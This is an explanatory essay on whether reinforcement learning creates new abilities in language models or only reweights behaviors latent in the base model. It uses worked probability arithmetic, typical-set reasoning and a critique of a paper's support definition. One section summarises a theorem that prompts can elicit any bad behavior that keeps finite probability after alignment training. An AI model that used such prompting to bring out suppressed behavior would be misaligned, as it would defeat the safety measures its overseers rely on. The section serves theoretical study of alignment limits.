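# Why the probability of a single text does not show whether a language model's behavior is latent

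## How a language model gives a text its probability

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any passage, how probable each possible next word is. A program picks one of those words, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Repeating this lets the model write an essay, a proof or software. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Later stages adjust the network. One of them is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely.

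After RL, models solve problems that they used to get wrong, and researchers disagree about why. Some think RL only brings out skills the model already had from pretraining, which they call latent. Others think it can teach new skills, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this view. The disagreement matters in practice because a developer could in principle find latent skills in the model before RL. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes roughly this kind of measurement, meant to forecast what RL will achieve before anyone runs it.

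Much of the argument depends on the probabilities that the earlier model gives to the texts the later model writes. These probabilities come from a short calculation, and knowing it makes the dispute easier to follow.

### Tokens, scores and the softmax

Language models work in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, describes a standard algorithm for choosing them, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a training text, merges the pair into a new unit and repeats. On the toy text "set new new renew reset renew", it first merges *n* with *e*, then *ne* with *w*, and a little later forms the prefix *re*. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, the vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens.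 Most English words are then single tokens, while rare words are split into several. In practice the algorithm usually starts from the 256 possible values of a byte rather than from characters, so the model can represent any text, including words that never occurred in its training data.

At each step the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores, which engineers call logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so they need a conversion before they can serve as probabilities. The softmax function does the converting. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

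P(token i) = exp(u_i) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_V)]

Here u_i is the score of token i, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives *all* a score of 1.2, *the* 0.9, *your* 0.1 and *that* −0.5. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. So *all* has a probability of 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44, and the other three have probabilities of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

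The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, however low its score. That probability can be tiny. For example, a token that scores 20 lower than another has about two billionths of the other's probability.

### Sampling and temperature

To generate text, a system chooses one token at a time from the model's list of probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. It gives the same output each time it is run on the same prompt, and the prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems instead sample, which means they draw each token at random according to its probability. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, pure sampling produces weird sentences because the tail of the distribution contains so many odd tokens that, although each is improbable, together they come up fairly often.

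The usual remedy is temperature. Before the softmax, the program divides every score by a number τ. A τ below 1 stretches the gaps between scores and so favors the tokens that were already ahead; a τ above 1 shrinks the gaps and flattens the distribution. For the four-word example the probabilities come out like this:

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
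| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00000004 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The textbook prints the two smallest entries as 0, which is only rounding. Even at τ = 0.1, *that* keeps a chance of about four in a hundred million. (Some popular sampling methods do cut the tail off entirely.)

A change in temperature that has a modest effect on the probability of one token can have an enormous effect on that of a long text. Suppose a text consisted of 500 choices like this one, with *all* chosen each time. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 would make the text about 10^62 times more probable, without any change to the network. A text's probability under a model therefore depends on the temperature, which by convention is τ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

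### The probability of a whole text

The model writes a text one token at a time, so the probability of the text is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule:

P(w_1 … w_n) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_n | w_1 … w_(n−1))

The bar means "given". When a prompt precedes the text, every factor is also conditional on the prompt, so the same solution can have very different probabilities after two differently worded questions.

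*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a much cruder model, which looks only at the previous word and takes its probabilities from counts in 9,332 sentences put to a restaurant-information system. For "I want English food" the factors are 0.25 for starting with *I*, 0.33 for *want* after *I*, 0.0011 for *English* after *want*, 0.5 for *food* after *English*, and 0.68 for stopping there. The product is 0.000031, about one in 32,000. The last factor is needed because without a symbol for "end of text" the probabilities would add up to one separately for each length instead of over all texts together.

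One in 32,000 is already a small probability for four ordinary words. Each further token multiplies it by a number that is at most 1, so the product can only shrink or stay the same, and it soon becomes too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. Programs therefore store logarithms of the probabilities and add them. A token's surprisal, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A token that was certain has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability one half has 0.69, and *English* after *want* has 6.8, about two thirds of the 10.4 nats for the whole question. Pretraining adjusts the network to lower the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next in the training text.

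Now take something closer to what a modern model writes: a worked solution to a math problem, 500 tokens long, whose tokens cost 0.5 nats each on average. Half a nat corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, so the typical token in this solution is one the model favors. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic. The total cost is 500 × 0.5 = 250 nats, and the probability of the solution is

e^-250 ≈ 2.7 × 10^-109,

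or 10^-109 in round terms. The number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10^80, a figure that the lecture slides *N-gram Language Models* (2026) use to give students a sense of scale. If every one of those atoms were a computer that had drawn a trillion solutions, the chance that this exact text had turned up among them would still be about one in 10^17.

The average doesn't show how the negative log probability is distributed across the tokens. The 250 nats could come from 500 moderately likely tokens, or from 450 tokens that were nearly certain and 50 that each had a probability below one percent. The probability of the whole text is the same either way. Researchers often report the average as perplexity, the exponential of the mean negative log probability per token, which here is e^0.5, or about 1.65. This is like choosing among fewer than two equally likely tokens at each step.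 It sounds less alarming than a probability of 10^-109, but anyone who knows the length of the text can convert one to the other.

### The base model and what RL does to it

Here, the base model is the model as it stands just before the reinforcement learning (RL) under discussion, because measuring what RL added requires a comparison with whatever it started from. Many researchers use the term only for a model fresh from pretraining, before instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, one of the main papers in the dispute, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from purely pretrained models for mathematics and from instruction-tuned ones for code, because open-source work on code usually starts from those.

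The RL discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Yue and colleagues' description, the model produces a solution to a problem, and an automatic verifier compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests on the code. The verifier returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then changes the network's parameters to raise the expected reward, in practice by raising the log probability of the sampled solutions that passed and lowering that of the ones that failed. The updated model then produces a new batch of solutions. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues sampled 8 solutions per problem at a time.

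No person writes example solutions in this loop. Training reinforces solutions that the model itself sampled, which is why some suspect that RLVR only amplifies behavior the model already has. If the model never samples a correct solution, every reward is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, then with 8 samples per problem, fewer than one round in a hundred will produce a correct solution to that problem.

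Experiments with small models support this suspicion in some cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The test used 29 grade-school word problems that the base model got wrong under greedy decoding and that the model got right after RL. When the base model was sampled on the same problems, about 24% of first draws were correct, and within 64 draws it had solved all 29. Correct answers already had appreciable probability under the base model, even though its greedy answers were wrong. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern more broadly. Base models caught up with their RL-trained versions, and then passed them, when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem.

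*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite result. Before RL, a 4-billion-parameter model fully solved none of the problems in Manufactoria-HAS, a family of synthetic tasks, even with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of RL, it solved the whole family. The jump from 0% to 100% seems too large to be a change of emphasis. But Qu points out that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability, so the failures before training do not prove that the base model lacked the solutions.

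Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the two possibilities elicitation and creation. Elicitation makes the model more reliable at producing what it could already produce in practice, and creation lets it produce what it could not. The distinction depends on what "could already produce" means. The base model's probabilities seem like the natural way to find out, since it assigns one to every text, including each solution that the RL-trained model writes.

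The probability of a single text supports two opposite answers to whether the base model could have written it. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the product over any finite text is also above zero, and the base model could have written any solution. But the 500-token solution has a probability of 10^-109, so in practice the base model would never have written it. The same is true of any other particular text with the same length and average log probability per token.

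## The claim that every behavior is latent

The argument that every behavior is latent starts from the fact that the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Suppose the gap between a network's highest and lowest scores is at most 40 at each step. The softmax denominator has V terms, where V is the vocabulary size, and none is larger than the term for the highest-scoring token. So even the lowest-scoring token has a probability of at least e^-40 / V, which is about 4 × 10^-23 for a vocabulary of 100,000. A text of 500 tokens then has a probability of at least that number raised to the 500th power, or about 10^-11,186. This is tiny but above zero, and the same argument works for any finite gap and any finite length.

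A model's nominal support is the set of all texts to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that if the scores are finite and nothing is masked, this set contains every finite text that the generation rules permit. RL changes the scores, but they stay finite. RL can't add a text to the nominal support, because the set already contains every permitted text.

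### What reward training does to the probabilities

The mathematics of reward training seems to strengthen the case. Many forms of RL for language models add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Write p(y) for the probability that the base model gives to a text y after some prompt, and q(y) for the probability under the trained model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

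KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as q puts more weight on texts that are improbable under p. Training then looks for the q that maximizes

E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p).

The first term is the average reward of the texts that q produces, and β, a positive number, sets the price of drift. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best possible q:

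q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof, which goes roughly as follows. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log q*(y) − β log p(y) + β log Z.

Put this into the objective. The terms with log p(y) cancel, and what remains is

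β log Z − β KL(q‖q*).

Z doesn't depend on q, so the only way to raise the objective is to shrink KL(q‖q*). This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so the best q is q*.

The optimum therefore multiplies each base probability by a factor, exp(r(y)/β) / Z. This factor is positive when the reward is finite, so a text has nonzero probability at the optimum exactly when it has nonzero probability under the base model. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a model that gives any probability to a text outside the base model's support would have an infinite KL divergence from the base model.

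Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, that the base model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and that β is 0.1. Then exp(r/β) is about 22,000 for correct solutions and 1 for wrong ones, and Z is about 23. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct solution by 957 and that of every wrong one by 0.04, so the success rate rises from 0.1% to 96%. If the 500-token solution with a probability of 10^-109 is correct, its probability rises to about 10^-106. Wu and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the correct solutions keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

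The change can also look sudden. Suppose a correct solution is a million times less probable than a popular wrong one. The gap is 13.8 in natural logarithms, and the reward outweighs it when 1/β exceeds 13.8. At β = 0.08 the correct solution is still about a quarter as probable as the wrong one, but at β = 0.06 it is 17 times as probable. Li and Liu use this threshold to explain why a rare behavior can seem to appear suddenly during training. A jump from never to always, like the one on the Manufactoria puzzles, therefore doesn't show that RL did anything except reweight.

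Real training only approximates the formula. The formula applies the reward to every text at once, but a training run can only reward texts it has sampled. According to *MInTRL* (2026), training on a limited number of samples behaves as if the reward were zero for any text too rare to be sampled. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to produce the formula's distribution with any setting of its parameters. Part of the reason could be the softmax bottleneck. A network's last layer computes its roughly 100,000 token scores from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't produce every combination of scores. But *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random last layer can get the probabilities of a fairly large number of top tokens right, so this restriction may matter little in practice.

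The penalty is also optional in RLVR. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the texts with the highest reward, and the base model's preferences among those texts no longer matter. The argument about support still holds, because a trained network still ends in a softmax, but the formula that relates the new probabilities to the old ones no longer applies.

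### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling can improve a model's answers without any training. It draws n texts from the base model, scores each with a reward function and returns the one with the highest score. This adds nothing to the nominal support, since the base model wrote every text returned, and it can raise the probability of a given text by at most a factor of n, because the text must be among the n draws to be chosen. With a thousand draws, the solution with probability 10^-109 would reach at most 10^-106.

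Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of best-of-n outputs. In their simplest example, the base model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. They also prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many earlier papers had used as the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, is only an upper bound. For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 nats. By comparison, a model that always produced one particular solution with probability e^−250 under the base model would have a KL divergence of 250 nats from it.

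*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence from the base model. It reports that best-of-n, which picks the highest-reward text from n base model samples, comes close to that limit on a safety dataset and a summarization dataset. Choosing among the base model's own texts therefore gets almost all the reward that training could get at the same KL divergence on these datasets, which might suggest that the trained behavior was already latent in the base model. The tests did not cover hard reasoning problems, though, where a thousand samples may not contain a single correct answer.

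### Where the premise fails

The argument needs every token to have a probability above zero at every step. In practice, the software that runs a model often breaks this condition:

- Some vocabularies contain reserved tokens that should never appear in an answer. The program masks them by setting their scores to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and drops the others. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Top-b* (2026), which proposes another rule of this kind, calls the group that remains the truncated support.
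- Under grammar-constrained decoding, the output has to follow a formal syntax, such as that of a programming language. The program masks each token that would break the syntax.
- Length limits rule out long texts. Wu and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens in one experiment, so a proof that needed 40,000 had no chance there.
- Computers round. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit "half precision" format is about 6 × 10^-8, so a token that scores 20 below the leader gets a probability of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens at a gap of about 104.

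The seed of a program's random-number generator also limits how many texts the program can write. If the seed has 64 bits and everything else is deterministic, the program can write at most 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, different answers to a given prompt. That is a tiny fraction of the possible 500-token texts.

Top-p sampling can make a text impossible to generate by excluding a single token. In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with p set to 0.95. In the four-word example from the previous section, that temperature gives probabilities of 0.55 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.09 for *your* and 0.03 for *that*. The first three add up to 0.97, which exceeds 0.95, so the program drops *that* and can never write "So long and thanks for that". By the chain rule, one token with zero probability makes the probability of the whole text zero. So no number of samples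 will produce a 500-token solution that contains one excluded token, even if the other 499 are nearly certain.

Under top-p, RL can add texts to the set of possible outputs. If training raised the score of *that* from −0.5 to 0.1, the same as *your*, the probabilities of the top three words would add up to only 0.92, and the program would keep all four words. Training can also remove words in this way. So the claim that RL never changes the support is false for many models as people run them.

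A defender of the claim can reply that these exclusions come from the software around the network, and that anyone can turn off top-p or use more precise arithmetic. This seems fair. The claim is then about an idealized model that samples from its full distribution with perfect arithmetic, and it is correct.

### Why the claim is empty

If a behavior counts as latent whenever its text has nonzero probability, the claim that every behavior is latent is equally correct for every network. An untrained network with random parameters, GPT-2 (released by OpenAI in 2019), and the best model available today have different vocabularies, but each can spell out any text, byte by byte if necessary. Up to the longest length all three can handle, they nominally give nonzero probability to the same texts. By this standard, the untrained network would have a latent ability to prove every theorem whose proof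 is short enough to fit, and a network trained to be a calculator would have a latent ability to answer "duck" to 2 + 2.

Nobody expects to elicit those proofs. Wu and colleagues argue that current RLVR mostly makes existing successes more reliable, and say it seems unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in a model like GPT-2. Nominal support doesn't explain this doubt. It also can't help a developer forecast which base model will gain most from RL, because all of them have it.

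The claim also seems impossible to disprove. Suppose a base model fails to solve a problem in a million attempts. A defender of the claim would say that the solution is still latent, because its probability is low but not zero. If RL then teaches the model to solve the problem every time, the defender would say the solution was latent all along. If RL fails, the defender would say the solution is still latent and the training was not good enough. The softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, so by this standard every behavior is latent in the model, whatever it learned in pretraining.

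Random typing makes a useful baseline. Imagine a program that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 with equal probability. It writes any given 500-token text with probability

(1/100,000)^500 = 10^-2500.

This program also has full nominal support. It has no parameters to train and has never seen a word of English, yet by the standard of nonzero probability it can do everything. Each token costs it 11.5 nats, against 0.5 nats for the base model in the earlier example, and over 500 tokens the base model's solution comes out about 10^2391 times more probable. Whatever the base model knows about mathematics must be somewhere in that difference, and a test that only asks whether the probability is above zero throws the difference away. (At a very high temperature, any model comes close to random typing.)

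Lowering the standard from certainty to "more probable than random typing" wouldn't help much. A model that has learned only which words are common in English would give almost any English text a higher probability than random typing would, including a fluent proof with a mistake in every line.

The researchers who might gain most from the claim do not rely on it. Li and Liu believe that a lot of RL just reweights what the base model can already do, but they call strict mathematical support "too weak for capability analysis" and instead use accessible support, which covers what a model can produce within a practical budget. Wahi, who also treats weight training as a way of redistributing probability, says that "literal support is usually the wrong distinction". Wu and colleagues measure whether a model's chance of solving a problem is above some positive threshold, because many correct texts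 are too improbable to show up in a finite sample. Li and Liu do keep a category for behaviors to which the base model gives no probability at all. For a softmax model, this category is empty unless one of the exclusions above applies, so the line between elicitation and creation has to be drawn among behaviors with small positive probabilities.

### A theorem about prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies whether training can make a model safe by making bad behavior rare. Its abstract states that for any behavior with a finite probability, some prompt will trigger it, and that longer prompts can make it more likely. On a quick reading, this theorem seems to support the claim that every behavior is latent, since a user could then elicit even a behavior with a tiny probability.

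The theorem assumes much more than a nonzero probability. It treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part with positive weight. Any distribution can be split in two, but the theorem adds two conditions. The ill-behaved part must stay bad on average after every prompt, and it must differ from the well-behaved part by at least a fixed amount of KL divergence per sentence, however long the text gets. Under these conditions, a prompt can shift the balance toward the ill-behaved part, and the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that part's initial weight. Choosing the most acceptable of n answers adds only a term in log n to that length.

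The random typist shows that the extra conditions are necessary. It gives every bad text a probability above zero, but each token it picks is independent of everything before it, so no prompt makes any behavior more or less likely. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model. For a real model, a nonzero probability doesn't show whether the bad behavior belongs to a coherent part of the distribution that a prompt can make more likely.

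It is uncertain whether real models split up in this way, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question to future work. They could not extract the two parts from an actual model, so they fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to behave badly and used the result as the ill-behaved part. The original model's behavior under longer prompts roughly followed the theory.

In their experiments, the ill-behaved part was about five times easier to distinguish in the model trained on human feedback than in the pretrained one. If this preliminary result holds up, safety training might make a behavior both rarer and easier to bring out with the right prompt. The paper presents this as an open conjecture.

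## The claim that an improbable text is an absent behavior

The opposite claim is that a behavior is absent if the base model would never write a certain text in practice, even though the softmax gives that text a tiny probability above zero. On this view, a trained model that writes the text has learned something new.

### The argument from finite samples

If a text has probability p, the chance that it turns up at least once in n independent samples is

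1 − (1 − p)^n,

which is never more than n × p. So a text with a probability far below 1/n will almost certainly not appear. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 samples for each math problem. For the 500-token solution from the earlier example, with its probability of 2.7 × 10^-109, that many samples give a chance of about 2 × 10^-105.

Training has the same limit, because it can only reward texts that the model has sampled. Even with a billion samples, the chance of drawing the 500-token solution would be only about 10^-100.

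This argument is correct for some behaviors. Suppose the verifier gives a reward only when the model writes one particular 20-digit number that nobody has published and the prompt doesn't hint at. The base model can only guess, so its chance per sample is about 10^-20, and the chance that a billion samples include the number is about 10^-11. Every reward will almost certainly be 0. If a later model produces the number on request, it must have learned the number some other way.

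A limit on the number of samples also excludes success by random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling from the vocabulary would eventually produce a correct chain of reasoning, given an astronomically large number of attempts. They set this case aside because nobody could run the experiment, and rely instead on correct answers that base models produced within 128 or 1,024 samples.

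The argument about training has one gap. All of a model's texts depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one sampled proof more likely also changes the probability of proofs the model never sampled. The change may be large for a proof that uses the same idea in different words. A text that training never rewarded can therefore become much more probable. Most solutions to math problems have an enormous number of such variants, although the 20-digit number has none.

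### Why a model's own answers fail the test

Treating a behavior as absent because a text is improbable would also rule out what the model does every day. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so nobody should expect to see the same order again. Every shuffle still produces an order, so the low probability shows only that nobody could have named that order in advance.

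Long texts from a language model behave in the same way. Let h be the entropy per token, which is the average surprisal in nats of the tokens when the model writes the text itself, and let L be the length in tokens. For large L, almost all of the probability belongs to a collection of about

e^(hL) texts, each with a probability of about e^(−hL).

This collection is called the typical set. Claude Shannon proved the basic result in 1948. It holds because the negative log probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and over many tokens the average surprisal settles close to h, just as the share of heads does over many coin flips. Nearly every text the model writes therefore has a total surprisal close to hL and a probability close to e^(−hL). Together these texts account for nearly all the probability, which must add up to one, so there must be about e^(hL) of them.

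With 500 tokens at 0.5 nats each, the typical set has about e^250, or 4 × 10^108, members. The 500-token solution, with probability 2.7 × 10^-109, is an ordinary member. The set is a tiny fraction of the 10^2500 possible texts of that length, which is why the base model writes mathematics and the random typist doesn't.

The formula gives only the approximate size of the exponent. Two texts whose average surprisals differ by 0.02 nats per token are equally typical for most purposes, but if both are 500 tokens long, one is about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The proof also assumes that the source's statistics stay steady throughout a text, which is not quite true of a model solving a problem. Its solution may be short or long, and a calculation is more predictable than the choice of method before it. The general picture still holds, because it requires only that surprisal keep accumulating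 as the text gets longer.

Even a single sentence that a language model produces can be very improbable. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and then sampled new sentences from it. One was "so what's going to happen?", which had a log probability of −17.4, or about one in 36 million. Another, about fisheries and a global financial crisis, had a log probability of −41.5, or about one in 10^18. LeBrun and colleagues point out that in natural language many rare events together account for a significant share of the total probability. They also expect new sentences to keep appearing in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text available for training today.

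For full solutions, Wu and colleagues report the average length of each model's responses and the average entropy per token. Multiplying the two gives the approximate surprisal of one response, shown in the last column below.

| Model | Problems | Correct responses | Average length (tokens) | Entropy per token (nats) | Probability of one typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 76% | 585 | 0.15 | 10^-38 |
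| DeepSeek-7B | MATH500 | 94% | 4,125 | 0.35 | 10^-630 |
| AceReason-14B | AMC 2023 | 99% | 7,239 | 0.13 | 10^-410 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 31% | 16,363 | 0.45 | 10^-3200 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the AMC and the AIME are American school contests. The product of two averages is a crude estimate, and the low sampling temperature in these experiments probably made the responses somewhat more probable than the table suggests. But the errors would have to be implausibly large to matter. If the true surprisal in the first row were half as large, the probability would be 10^-19, still far too low to expect that response in 8,192 samples.

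Qwen2.5-32B solves three quarters of the MATH500 problems on an average attempt, although each correct solution it writes is a text that it had practically no chance of writing. If an improbable text were an absent behavior, the model could solve hardly any of these problems. If it answers the same question 8,192 times and its answers run to 500 tokens at half a nat per token, the chance that any two answers match word for word is about 10^-101.

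Using the probability of a single text to test whether a behavior is absent also fails for models after RL. The RL-trained model AceReason-14B gets 99% of its answers on the AMC problems right, yet a typical answer has a probability of about 10^-410 under that same model. If the base model's tiny probability showed that RL created the behavior, the trained model's tiny probability would show that RL failed to create it.

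The claim goes wrong because the researcher picks a text after the trained model has written it, then asks how likely the base model was to write exactly that text. Almost any long text picked this way is improbable, including the base model's own last answer.

### The most probable text can be a bad one

A text's high probability doesn't show what a model is best at, any more than a low probability shows that a behavior is absent. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and you flip it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.9^1000, or about 10^-46. A sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails has a probability of only about 10^-141. Yet you will see close to 900 heads every time and never 1,000, because a huge number of sequences have about 100 tails and only one has none. The all-heads sequence is therefore outside the typical set, the group of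 sequences with about 900 heads, even though it is more probable than any sequence in that set.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) reports a real example from a neural network that translated English into German. Such systems usually look for a highly probable translation with beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations in parallel and drops the others. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne used an exact search that was guaranteed to find it. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

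A translation model can give an empty text a higher probability than a good translation, because the translation's probability is a product over all its tokens, while the empty text's is just the probability of stopping immediately. Suppose the model stops immediately with a probability of one in a thousand, which is a negative log-probability of 6.9 nats. A good translation of 25 tokens at 0.5 nats each has a total of 12.5 nats, so the empty text is about 270 times as probable as that particular translation. Sampling would still produce the empty text only about once in a thousand tries. The other 999 would mostly be translations, in many different wordings.

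Stahlberg and Byrne's model is old, so the figure of one half is weak evidence about current systems. But the arithmetic applies to any model that gives a short, useless reply a small but fixed probability. If a question needs a 5,000-token solution, a reply such as "I don't know" can easily be a model's most probable single answer even when the model nearly always solves the problem.

### How the mistake got into *The Invisible Leash?*

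The version of Wu and colleagues' *The Invisible Leash?* dated February 2026 contains the mistake in its central definition, although its experiments avoid it.

That version starts sensibly. It replaces nominal support with empirical support, the correct solutions that a model can realistically find with a limited number of samples. Multiple reasoning traces with the same verified outcome, the authors write, are "treated as a single equivalence class". But the formula a few lines later is about individual texts. For a question x, with C the set of correct completions and q the base model's distribution, it reads

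supp_ε(q) = { y in C : q(y | x) > ε }.

A completion y is in the support if the probability of that single text is above the cutoff ε. By this definition, RLVR expands the support if it raises a correct completion from below the cutoff to above it, and shrinks the support if it lowers a correct completion from above the cutoff to below it.

An appendix gives a value for ε. If a correct completion does not appear in k samples, then with 95% confidence its probability is at most −ln(0.05) / k. For k = 8,192, this bound is 2.996 / 8,192, or 3.66 × 10^-4.

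On MATH500, responses from DeepSeek-1.5B, one of the study's base models, average 5,700 tokens with an entropy of 0.42 nats per token, so a typical one has a probability of about 10^-1040, which is below the cutoff. The model answers 85% of these problems correctly on an average attempt, yet its support under the formula is empty for practically all of them. The RL-trained model's support is empty too, so by the formula RLVR couldn't have preserved, expanded or shrunk anything. The paper's tables nevertheless list 497 preserved solutions on MATH500 alone, because the experiments counted questions for which at least one sampled response passed the verifier. In line with the paper's sentence about equivalence classes, the experiments treated all correct responses to a question as one class, while the formula treats each response separately.

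The confusion did more damage in the theory. The February version includes a proof that RLVR can't bring new solutions into the support, meaning that the trained model's support lies inside the base model's. It first bounds how fast a token's probability can grow and then multiplies over the whole text. After K updates with step size η, the probability of a text of T tokens has grown by at most a factor of

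e^(2ηTK).

The proof then takes ε to zero and concludes that the text stays outside the support, because any finite multiple of a vanishingly small number is still negligible. But in the experiments ε is 3.66 × 10^-4, so the probability of a text at the cutoff needs to grow by a factor of only about 2,700 to reach 1. The bound also allows a much larger factor than that. With a step size of 0.001, 250 updates and a text of 500 tokens, the exponent is 250, so even a text with probability e^-250 could become certain without violating the bound.

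A later version of the paper replaces the single text with a sum. It writes c for the total probability that the base model gives to all the correct completions of a question:

c = q(C_x | x) = the sum of q(y | x) over all correct y.

A question is accessible if c is above ε. This can be true even when every individual solution has a probability of 10^-1000, provided there are enough of them. The definition now matches what the experiments counted, and the statistics make sense too. In the later version, zero successes in 8,192 responses imply with 95% confidence that the chance of one response passing the verifier is at most 3.66 × 10^-4. A model with a success rate above that bound would probably have succeeded at least once. The earlier version applied nearly the same bound to the probability of one exact text, which nobody expected to see anyway.

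The change also reverses a theoretical conclusion. The later version analyzes the ideal reward training described earlier, which raises the probability of every correct text by the same factor. With pass-or-fail rewards, this multiplies the odds of success on a question by a fixed number. If a question has c = 10^-5, well below the cutoff, and training multiplies its odds by 100, its success rate rises to about 10^-3 and it becomes accessible, although each separate solution may still be extremely improbable. No accessible question can become inaccessible, because the factor is never below one. Every question accessible to the base model is therefore accessible to the reweighted model, whereas the February version had claimed that the trained model's support lay inside the base model's.

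The same result weakens an explanation in the February version. Wu and colleagues had found that RL-trained models lost access to more problems than they gained, and they suggested that reweighting pushes down rare correct solutions, so that a model does worse when it gets many attempts. The later version proves that ideal reweighting can't lower the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, for any k. The losses in the experiments must therefore have another cause, and an obvious candidate is training on limited samples with parameters that all questions share.

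### Perplexity as evidence of latency

A researcher can check whether a text is about as probable as the texts the base model writes itself, which is a less strict test than requiring its probability to be large. Dividing the log probability by length makes the comparison easier, so in practice people compare perplexities. In effect, they check whether the trained model's text would fit into the base model's typical set.

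Yue and colleagues argued that RLVR adds no new reasoning, partly by having the base model score responses from RL-trained models. The base model gave these responses a per-token probability at least as high as that of its own responses, and often higher. From this and a comparison of which problems each model could solve, they concluded that the base model's distribution already included the trained model's reasoning paths.

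A participant in an online discussion of the paper found the same pattern in an informal test with much larger models. The participant asked OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, for a short script that transposes a matrix written as a string. Under GPT-4's base model, the answer had an average log probability of −0.90 per token (perplexity 2.5). The base model's own continuation of the bare question, sampled at temperature 1, averaged −1.87 (perplexity 6.5).

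The low perplexity in this result is weak evidence that o4-mini's skill at this task was latent in GPT-4's base model, though it may well have been, since the script is easy. The result comes from one question and one answer from each model. The base model had no instruction to answer helpfully, and it may ramble after a bare question, which would make its own text surprising for reasons unrelated to programming. The participant could also score only o4-mini's final answer, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's raw reasoning, where it would have done any difficult work.

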